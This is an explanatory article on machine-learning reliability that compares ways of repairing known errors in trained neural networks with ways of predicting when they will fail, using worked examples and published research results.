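# Repairing known failures in trained neural networks, compared with predicting when they will fail

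## What is the difference between predicting a failure and repairing it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input x, such as a photograph or a passage of text turned into numbers, and computes an output f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights. Training adjusts θ in many small steps until the outputs match a large collection of examples. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the network gives the same output each time it receives the same input. (A chatbot's replies vary mostly because the software around the network picks at random among likely next words.) Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, deliberately chosen dataset, and it produces new weights θ′.

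The network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. Unlike the network's weights, activations are specific to each input. A tool can read activations without altering anything or overwrite them mid-computation, and neither changes the weights.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe this list as the residual stream, a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer first adds the output of its attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and then the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each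 position separately. In symbols, the state x becomes y = x + attention(x), and y then becomes y + MLP(y). Researchers often treat the MLP as a lookup memory whose first half detects a pattern and whose second half writes associated information back into the stream. Because the blocks only add to the stream, one can split the final state into a contribution from each block, which is why it makes sense to look for the part responsible for a mistake.

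### Scoring an answer and changing it

A failure predictor is a second function, r, that takes the input, the output or the activations and returns a score for how likely the output is to be wrong. It does not change the network's parameters θ. The score helps a user only if someone acts on it, usually by setting a threshold τ. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives a typical rule, which is to return the answer if r(x) ≤ τ and abstain otherwise. To choose τ, the developer takes a held-out set of questions with known answers and picks the largest threshold at which the error rate among the answered questions stays within a target. The score can come from the network's output probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input.

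*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, uses the standard terms for measuring how well this works. Coverage is the fraction of inputs that still get an answer, and selective risk is the average loss (here, the error rate) among those answers. With a useful predictor, a stricter threshold lowers both. An expert can still consider a withheld answer as a low-confidence candidate.

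*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) formally defines the combined system as one that returns either the network's original prediction or a special rejection symbol, so the system cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one, however good the predictor is.

A repair changes f. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Mo and colleagues (2026) define the task for image classifiers as modifying a model so that it correctly classifies a given set of inputs it previously got wrong. The most direct way is to replace θ with θ′. Ordinary retraining does this too, but Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) point out in *RepTran* that retraining is meant to improve overall performance, whereas a repair is meant to correct one type of mistake and preserve the rest of the model's behavior.

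A repair can also leave the original weights unchanged and add new components to the network. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, a system that stores corrections in a list. For each new input, a small classifier estimates whether any stored correction applies. If so, a separate small network uses that correction to produce the answer. Otherwise, the original network produces it.

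Steering changes a network's activations. It replaces h, the list of activations at some layer, with h + a‖h‖w, where w is a direction in activation space and a sets the strength of the change.

Probing and steering can use the same direction w, one to read and the other to write, but even a very accurate probe does not necessarily provide a repair. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment in three language models, holding constant the disturbance to unrelated text. The best direction for detecting differed from the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A good detector has to discount variation among examples of the same class, which tilts it away from the line joining the two class averages. Steering worked best closer to that line.

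### Patches outside the network

Developers can also change what goes into the network or what comes out of it. They can add an instruction to the prompt, filter the output for certain names or phrases, or have the software look up a document and include it with the question.

A Norwegian case shows the difference. Fortune (2025) reported that Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was and got the false answer that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and sentenced to 21 years in prison. The privacy group noyb helped him file a complaint against OpenAI. By then, according to Dawn (2025), ChatGPT had begun to search the internet and no longer identified him as a murderer, but noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system. noyb was objecting that the failure had been patched rather than repaired. If the model's weights still make the story a likely answer,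 it can come back whenever the search does not run or finds nothing useful. In October 2026, Jansen reported in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the case.

Outside patches can still be a good choice. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied documents that give familiar words a private meaning, such as a contract in which "Trademarks" covers only the names in an attached exhibit. On 761 multiple-choice questions about made-up company vocabularies, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 69.9% without the definitions and 96.6% with them. Supplying the definition corrected 209 answers and made 6 correct ones wrong. When the model instead wrote its own definition from general knowledge, 86 answers were corrected and 79 correct ones became wrong, for almost no net gain. The weights were the same throughout,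 and all the benefit came from the information the patch added.

The border between patch and repair is partly convention. Like a patch, SERAC leaves the original network unchanged, but *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as editing, along with a method that works entirely through the prompt. There is still a reason to separate SERAC from patches, because it has its own trained part that produces the corrected answer. An instruction or a pasted document helps only if the unchanged network uses it, and a filter can only block or alter what the network has already produced.

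### What a repair needs

A predictor can score an answer that nobody has checked, but repairing a failure requires, among other things, that somebody has observed it and can reproduce it.

A repair also needs a correct target. In the Holmen case, everyone can agree that the murder story should be removed, but someone still has to decide what replaces it, perhaps a short true description or a statement that the model has no information about him. If the target is wrong, the repair would introduce an error. Wu and Xiao had a model draft their answer keys, then had two models check 20 keys from each of their four sources. Both checkers supported 18 of the 20 keys for the made-up vocabularies, but only 3 of the 20 for questions drawn from Reddit communities.

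A repair also has a scope, which is the set of inputs on which the output should change. Mitchell and colleagues used the correction "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", which was accurate when they wrote. Its scope includes rewordings of the question and questions whose answers follow from the correction, such as whether Theresa May is prime minister. Some inputs look related but are out of scope. For example, after a correction about the class of one warship, the USS Lawrence, the model should give the same answer as before about the class of the USS Sumner. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the right scope may be ambiguous or unknown, so in practice the person making the repair defines it by choosing examples that are in scope and examples that are not.

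With a target and a scope in hand, one can measure three things. Hsueh and colleagues define them as follows, with x the input of a correction and y its intended answer:

- Success on the target (they call it reliability) is the share of corrections for which f(x; θ′) = y.
- Generalisation is the same share computed over neighbouring inputs, traditionally rewordings of x.
- Locality is the share of inputs outside the scope for which f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ), meaning that the output is what it was before.

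A repair can make the intended change and still affect outputs it should leave alone. Hsueh and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to London. The edited model may place the Louvre in London as intended but also mention London in unrelated contexts. Generalisation means something slightly different for image classifiers, where the known failure is a type of mistake, such as confusing one class with another. A repair generalises if it also corrects that mistake on new images.

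Locality compares the new output with the old output, not with the truth. A wrong answer outside the scope that stays wrong therefore counts in the repair's favour. To see whether the network has got better or worse, one has to know which answers were right before and after. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues, in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, sort every test input into one of four cells:

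| | Wrong after the repair | Right after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong before** | not repaired | repaired |
| **Right before** | broken (a regression) | not broken |

The repair rate is the number of answers repaired divided by the number of wrong answers targeted. The break rate is the number of answers broken divided by the number that were originally right. These denominators can differ greatly. In the best case that the *RepTran* paper reports, the repair fixed 95.2% of the targeted mistakes and broke 0.9% of the right answers. But the test set had 21 targeted mistakes and about 9,118 right answers, so the repair fixed 20 and broke roughly 80. (It may also have corrected some untargeted mistakes, which neither rate counts.) You et al. instead divide the number of broken answers, or regressions, by the size of the whole test set and call the result the negative flip rate. They argue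 that regressions can matter even when total accuracy rises, because a doctor who is used to the old version of a diagnostic model can miss the new version's unfamiliar mistakes.

### A worked comparison

Suppose 1,000 people each give a network one input, and the network answers 100 of the inputs wrongly. A predictor flags 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong and 40 are right. If the operator withholds all the flagged answers, 100 people get no answer. The other 900 get answers, 40 of which are wrong, an error rate of 4.4%.

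Suppose the operator instead has a repair that fixes 50 wrong answers and breaks 20 right ones. Everyone gets an answer, and 70 of the 1,000 answers are wrong (7%).

| | Answers given | Wrong | Error rate | Right | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 900 | 0 |
| Withhold flagged answers | 900 | 40 | 4.4% | 860 | 100 |
| Repair | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | 930 | 0 |
| Repair, then withhold | 917 | 28 | 3.1% | 889 | 83 |

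The predictor gives a lower error rate, but the repair leaves more people with a right answer. Withholding answers leaves fewer people with a right answer than using no tool at all (860 against 900). Which matters more depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a missing answer does 1 unit of harm and a wrong answer does c units, withholding does 40c + 100 units of harm and the repair does 70c, so withholding is better once c exceeds about 3.3. The value of c is probably lower than that for a film recommendation and surely higher for a drug dose, particularly if a pharmacist is there to handle the withheld cases.

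The last row combines the tools, on the optimistic assumption that after the repair the predictor still catches 60% of the wrong answers and flags the same small share of right ones. When Ishimoto and colleagues applied Arachne, an automated repair method, to small image classifiers, the mistakes it failed to repair were those the network had made with high confidence. The right answers it broke tended to be low-confidence ones. A predictor based on confidence would flag much the same low-confidence answers. In the extreme case, all 50 fixes fall among the 60 wrong answers that the predictor had already flagged, and all 20 regressions fall among the 40 right answers it had flagged. The 40 high-confidence mistakes still reach users. If the network now has high confidence in the 50 corrected answers, the repair still increases coverage to 950 people, of whom 40 (4.2%) get a wrong answer.

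Ishimoto and colleagues trained a predictor on these confidence measures to forecast which right answers a repair would break. It ranked a broken answer above an unbroken one about 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for forecasting which wrong answers the repair would fix was about 77%. A developer could use such forecasts to decide whether a repair is worth running.

One can also use the predictor to choose where to intervene. Sadeghi and Becker steered three language models toward answering "unknown" on factual questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among wrong answers that varied when the models were asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points among wrong answers that the models kept repeating. When they steered only on questions that a probe had flagged, the method protected the right answers, but it passed the test they had set in advance in only one of the three models.

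## How do tools predict that a network will fail, and what do they leave unfixed?

An image classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the logits for cat, fox and dog are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.67. A language model does the same calculation for every token it writes, with one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The top probability takes less extra computation than any other failure predictor, because the network already produces it.

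Nothing in the formula makes answers given at 0.67 right 67% of the time. Calibration is the match between the two, and the usual measure of a mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

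For example, a network might give 600 answers at 95% confidence and get 90% of them right, then give another 400 at 70% confidence and get 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. ECE depends on the choice of bins, so researchers often also report the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

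*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had been getting worse even as networks made fewer mistakes. It found that temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax, was the simplest remedy and often the most effective. The developer chooses the T that best fits the probabilities to a held-out set of labelled examples, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains. With T = 2, the logits (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0.5, 0). The probability of "cat", the first class, falls from 0.67 to 0.51, and the other two rise to 0.31 and 0.19.

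The answer is still "cat" at any temperature. If z_i is larger than z_j, then z_i/T is larger than z_j/T for any positive T. The exponential function preserves this order, and the classes all share one denominator, so the probabilities stay in the same order too, even when a very high temperature pushes all three toward one third. Temperature scaling therefore never changes an answer, whether right or wrong. A chatbot that draws its next token at random will pick unlikely tokens more often at a high temperature, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a more general method that multiplies the logits by a matrix. This method is a small repair, because it can reorder the classes and so change the answer.

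### Choosing which inputs to answer

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than deep learning. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when declining is better than risking an error. With the penalties used earlier (1 for a missing answer, c for a wrong one), an answer that is right with probability p has an average penalty of (1 − p)c, so the classifier should answer only when p is above 1 − 1/c. For c = 10 the cutoff is 90%. Calibration matters a good deal here, because if answers given at 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, their average penalty is 2.5, compared with 1 for withholding them.

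A risk score also has to rank wrong answers as riskier than right ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. A network that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which answers are wrong. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Temperature scaling does little to improve ranking, and with two classes it doesn't change the order of the inputs at all.

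Moving the cutoff from strict to lenient traces a curve of error rate against coverage, the share of inputs answered. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows how much a better score can improve that curve. When the model Qwen-7B answered the 80% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a school science test, for which its answers had the highest average log-likelihood, it got 36.9% of them wrong. When the 80% were chosen by the model's own judgment of its answers, it got 27.1% wrong. With a 10% limit on errors, the change raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the error rate at 80% coverage fell less, from 44.4% to 39.5%.

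### What conformal prediction guarantees

A cutoff that worked on held-out data can do worse on new inputs by chance. Conformal prediction accounts for this, but it returns a set of possible labels rather than a single label.

1. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training. For each, compute s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
2. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the n values of s and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
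3. For a new input, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest value is 0.8, the picture above gets the set {cat, fox}, since both labels have a probability of at least 0.2.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any network, however bad, because a bad network gets larger sets. The guarantee requires only that the new input and the n examples be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The value of s for the new input is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time.

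The 90% is an average over inputs and over possible draws of the 99 examples. It is not guaranteed for each kind of input, or for the sets an operator is most likely to act on. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images get a set with every label in it, and the other 500 get a single label, which is wrong for 100 of them. The sets contain the right label 900 times out of 1,000, but someone who acts on the single labels is wrong 20% of the time. Other methods directly bound the error rate on the inputs the network answers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that rejects enough inputs to keep this rate below a chosen level with high probability.

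### Asking a language model how sure it is

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is a poor guide to whether the sentence is true, because the model can spread its probability over many wordings of the same fact. Companies that sell access to their models also often hide these probabilities. The simplest alternative is to prompt the model to state its confidence in its answer as a number.

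ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each and asked for an answer and a probability. The questions covered physical puzzles, exact arithmetic, word-for-word recall of famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, whose stated probabilities fell mostly near 25% or above 80%. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so some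 of the spread comes from how much each model knew.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from an earlier generation, the newest of which were o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. Like people, the models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the actual age. The researchers checked these probabilities against US life tables. On the hardest version, the average stated probability was 34.2% and the true one was 9.6%. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better on this test, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat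 models.

Part of the problem may be that a network's stated confidence does not use all the information the network has computed. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations encode well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction and stated confidence along another, nearly perpendicular direction.

### Comparing repeated answers

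A chatbot's replies vary from one try to the next, and the variation is itself informative. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model that names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib on some tries and a similar-sounding wrong one on others. Their method samples ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing, counting two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy over the groups:

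H = −Σ_C P(C) log₂ P(C)

Here P(C) is the probability of group C, which we can estimate as its share of the samples. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Canada four times and answers Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver and Toronto. The shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the entropy is 1.5 bits, a warning that the answer is unreliable. If the model had answered Toronto all four times, the entropy would have been zero even though the answer would still have been wrong.

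Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models such as LLaMA 2 that are now several generations old. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, and 0.687 for a probe on the model's activations.

### Reading the activations

Probes have improved since, largely because their training data has improved. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had language models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and marked it as supported or not. The researchers used these labels to train a linear probe, which multiplies the activations h at one late layer by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function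 σ to get a probability p = σ(w·h + b). The probe scores each token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. A variant that also trains small additions to the network's weights reached 0.90. Unlike a linear probe, this variant changes what the model writes unless the developer trains it not to. The labels were also far from perfect, since in a test with planted errors the labelling pipeline caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

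A probe can also run before the model has written anything. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on activations taken just after a model had read a trivia question. The probes predicted whether its answer would be right, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. They also worked on other sets of factual questions. Reasoning makes this prediction harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems at low, medium and high reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information was in the activations but less accessible to a linear probe.

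### Errors that look like right answers

Some wrong answers come with few signs of uncertainty. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong, and separated the errors that varied from those that recurred every time. They then tested several predictors on each kind of error. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

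| Predictor | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on a different question set | 0.91 | 0.73 |

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled, that answer gets the lowest possible semantic entropy score, meaning the lowest predicted risk. Some right answers vary a little and score higher, so semantic entropy does worse than a coin flip at telling these repeated errors from right answers. Larger models made fewer of the errors that vary but about as many of the repeated ones, so the share of errors that are hard to catch grew with model size.

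In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found the same problem in a commercial model. Students on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers, 50 each time they tested a model on a question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. The students had not recorded which version of each model they used, but when Ding repeated part of the test with fixed versions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more often than GPT-4.1 mini's and were no more accurate.

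Unlike most leading models today, GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning with two Qwen3 models that can run with it on or off using the same weights. On five benchmarks and at both model sizes, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the larger model on a set of competition mathematics problems, that chance rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the model was wrong more often than right by a factor of about 2.7. Users of a reasoning model therefore see fewer errors, but repeated sampling exposes a smaller share of them.

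A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it contains the correct one. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of hallucinations on questions where the model contained the correct answer, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues passed each answer through another model and combined probes on both models. For the probe trained on the same question set, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Such differences may shrink as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

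### When the inputs change

Developers fit or tune a predictor on one set of inputs, and it can fail when people send a different kind. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites a 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as images became less like the training data. The probes of Obeso and colleagues lost about 0.10 of AUROC on long answers when all the training examples were short. A conformal guarantee also stops holding when inputs come from a new source, because they are no longer exchangeable with the old examples, so a hospital that buys a new scanner would need to label a fresh set of images.

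Even a change of settings can make a predictor misleading. In one of Althoubi's networks, final answers given a high probability tended to be right with reasoning turned off, but wrong with it turned on. A developer who tuned a probability cutoff in one mode and then switched to the other would withhold the answers more likely to be right.

### What a warning can set off

The simplest response to a high risk score is to decline to answer. Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without a probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The researchers had the system stop and decline whenever any token's risk score passed a threshold. Accuracy on the attempted questions rose, but when the system reduced hallucinations meaningfully, it also lost about half of the correct answers, which they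 judged too many for practical use.

The system can instead try again, perhaps by taking the majority of several answers. This helps only with errors that vary between attempts. The system can also look the answer up, if a reliable source exists, or pass the question to a stronger model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among several models for each mathematics problem, and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. But routing depends on the quality of the score used to choose the model. When Ding used agreement to decide which questions to pass from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1, the combination did worse than GPT-4.1 mini alone.

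Human review works for any kind of error the reviewer can recognise, but it is limited by the reviewer's time. Obeso and colleagues' best probe detects about 72% of invented items while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones. If a set of documents contained 1,000 names, dates and citations, 100 of them invented, the probe would flag 72 invented items and 90 genuine ones. The reviewer would have to check 162 items, and the probe would miss the other 28 invented ones.

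### The case for leaving the network alone

An operator might reasonably add a good predictor and leave the network unrepaired. Because the network stays the same, the system may withhold a right answer but cannot turn it into a wrong one. If the predictor is poor, the operator can switch it off and return to the old system. Operators can also set different thresholds for different uses of the same network.

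A tool can predict that a network will fail without anyone knowing why it fails. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labels that marked which items the model had invented, with no theory of why it had invented them.

The strongest reason to predict failures, and not only repair known ones, is that a predictor can catch failures nobody has catalogued. People use language models for too many things for any list of known failures to be complete. On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe trained on invented names and dates also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.86, which a patch for a particular false citation would not do.

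The case for prediction is weakest for errors that the model repeats with confidence. Predictors tend to miss these errors, and even when they flag one, the next person to ask the same question gets another refusal or referral. But an error that recurs every time is easy to reproduce, which is one of the things a repair needs. Answers that change from one try to the next are easier to predict but harder to identify as a single known failure, so prediction and repair partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

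### Tests that reward guessing

A model may still answer when its activations indicate that it is likely to be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this largely to how developers score their models. They expect some errors after the initial training on text. For example, they argue that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that reply. Of ten widely used benchmarks that they examined, nine gave none and the tenth gave partial credit. When "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so always guessing gives the highest expected score.

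They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses one point at t = 0.5 and nine points at t = 0.9. The mathematics is sound, but it describes an ideal test-taker. A survey of ten benchmarks does not settle the empirical question of whether developers optimize for benchmark scores closely enough for new scoring rules to change how their models behave.

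At least one prominent benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), now scores this way. It gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for declining, which corresponds to t = 0.5. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. At its publication in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of all its responses were wrong.

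Scores have risen a great deal since. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that dropped questions most models could already answer, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and has a net score of 67, so it must be wrong on about 12% of the questions. That is more than half of those it does not get right. Most of the improvement over GPT-5 comes from answering more questions correctly, rather than from declining a larger share of the rest. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so a leading model can learn to decline instead of guessing. But a low rate is not impressive by itself, since the far smaller LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8% and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

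Training a model to say "I don't know" goes beyond predicting failures because it changes the model's weights. Like any other repair, it can have side effects, such as refusals on questions that the model used to answer correctly. Training for other goals can also weaken abstention. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that fine-tuning models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

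A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors just because it answers fewer questions, so its error rate alone does not show that it has become better at recognising its mistakes. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing it with the original model, using a confidence threshold on the original so that both answer the same share of questions. If the trained model answers 70% of questions, it has improved only if it makes fewer errors on them than the original model makes on the 70% it is most confident about.

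## How are wrong answers repaired in image classifiers, and how often does it work?

Much of the research on repair comes from software engineers working with image classifiers. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so researchers can use labelled images to count how many answers a repair fixed and how many it broke. You et al. found 36 methods for correcting wrong predictions in the literature. They sorted these into three families by where the designers assume the fault lies: in the model as a whole (usually because of its training data), in particular layers, or in individual neurons. A neuron is one unit of a layer, which takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and passes on a single number.

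### Data, layers and neurons

If a network fails because its training data had too few images of some kind, the natural remedy is to train it on more of them, but it is hard to find out which kind. In *HUDD*, Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) describe a tool for this, which they tested on networks for cars. For each image the network got wrong, HUDD computes a heatmap that scores how much every neuron contributed to the output. It then groups images with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that failures with the same cause involve the same neurons. It repeats the grouping for every layer and keeps the layer that gives the tightest groups.

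An engineer can look through a group to see what its images have in common, such as faces all turned to one side. HUDD also searches a pool of unlabelled images for ones that resemble the group, and the engineer labels these and retrains the network with them. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) reports that HUDD has also exposed errors caused by incomplete class definitions, which more images with the same labels would not fix.

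DeepRepair creates new training images instead of collecting them. It learns the visual style of the failing images, such as blur or fog, applies that style to other images, and fine-tunes the network on the results. Apricot uses only the original training data. It trains a set of submodels, each on a different part of that data. When the main network gets an image wrong, Apricot moves its weights toward those of the submodels that got the image right and away from those that got it wrong.

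Layer methods change the network more selectively. 3M-DNN cuts the network into sections and searches for the smallest change that corrects the failures. REASSURE adds a small patch network that takes effect only around the failing inputs. Both rely on mathematical solvers, which can sometimes prove that a repair works but limit the kinds of network these methods can handle.

Neuron methods usually change the fewest weights. Most first estimate which weights matter most for the failures, then search for better values. NeuRecover, for example, searches copies of the network saved during training for one that still classified the image correctly.

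### Arachne step by step

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) is based on a technique for fixing ordinary programs, which is to find the suspicious parts, try changes, and keep those that pass more tests. It needs a set of images that the network gets wrong, ideally all in the same way, such as cats labelled as dogs, and another set that the network gets right.

1. For each weight w, Arachne computes the gradient ∂L/∂w. The loss L measures how far the output is from the correct label, so the gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would change the error.
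2. It also computes the weight's forward impact, meaning its influence on the output. For a weight w_ij from neuron i to neuron j, this is (o_i·w_ij / Σ_l o_l·w_lj) · ∂O/∂o_j, where o is a neuron's activation and O is the final output. The fraction is the weight's share of everything flowing into neuron j, and the second factor is how strongly neuron j affects the output.
3. It makes both calculations on the failures and on an equally large random sample of right answers, then divides the failure value by one plus the right-answer value. A weight gets a high score if it matters a lot for the failures and little for the right answers.
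4. It keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. If three weights score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5), the last one drops out because the middle one beats it on both. In the main tests, this left an average of 8 to 14 weights, depending on the dataset.
5. It searches for new values for these weights by differential evolution. The search starts with 100 random candidates, each a full list of new values. To challenge a candidate x, it picks three others, a, b and c, computes a + F(b − c) with F between 0.5 and 1, and mixes the result into x. The new list replaces x if the network performs at least as well with it. This goes on for up to 100 rounds.

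To judge performance in the last step, Arachne gives each image a score s, which is 1 if the label is right and 1/(1 + loss) if it is wrong. The total to maximise is

Σ s (images that were right) + α · Σ s (images that were wrong)

The constant α determines how many right answers the search can break to fix one failure. Suppose every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and so scores 0.5. With the default α of 10, fixing a failure adds 5 points and breaking a right answer subtracts 0.5, so the search would accept a change that fixes one failure and breaks nine right answers.

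### What a dozen weights can fix

To test the first four steps, Sohn and colleagues added noise to a single weight until the network's answers changed on at least 0.1% of the images. Arachne ranked the damaged weight above more than 99% of the others. Ordinary errors are harder to trace because many weights probably contribute to each one, and nobody knows which weights they are.

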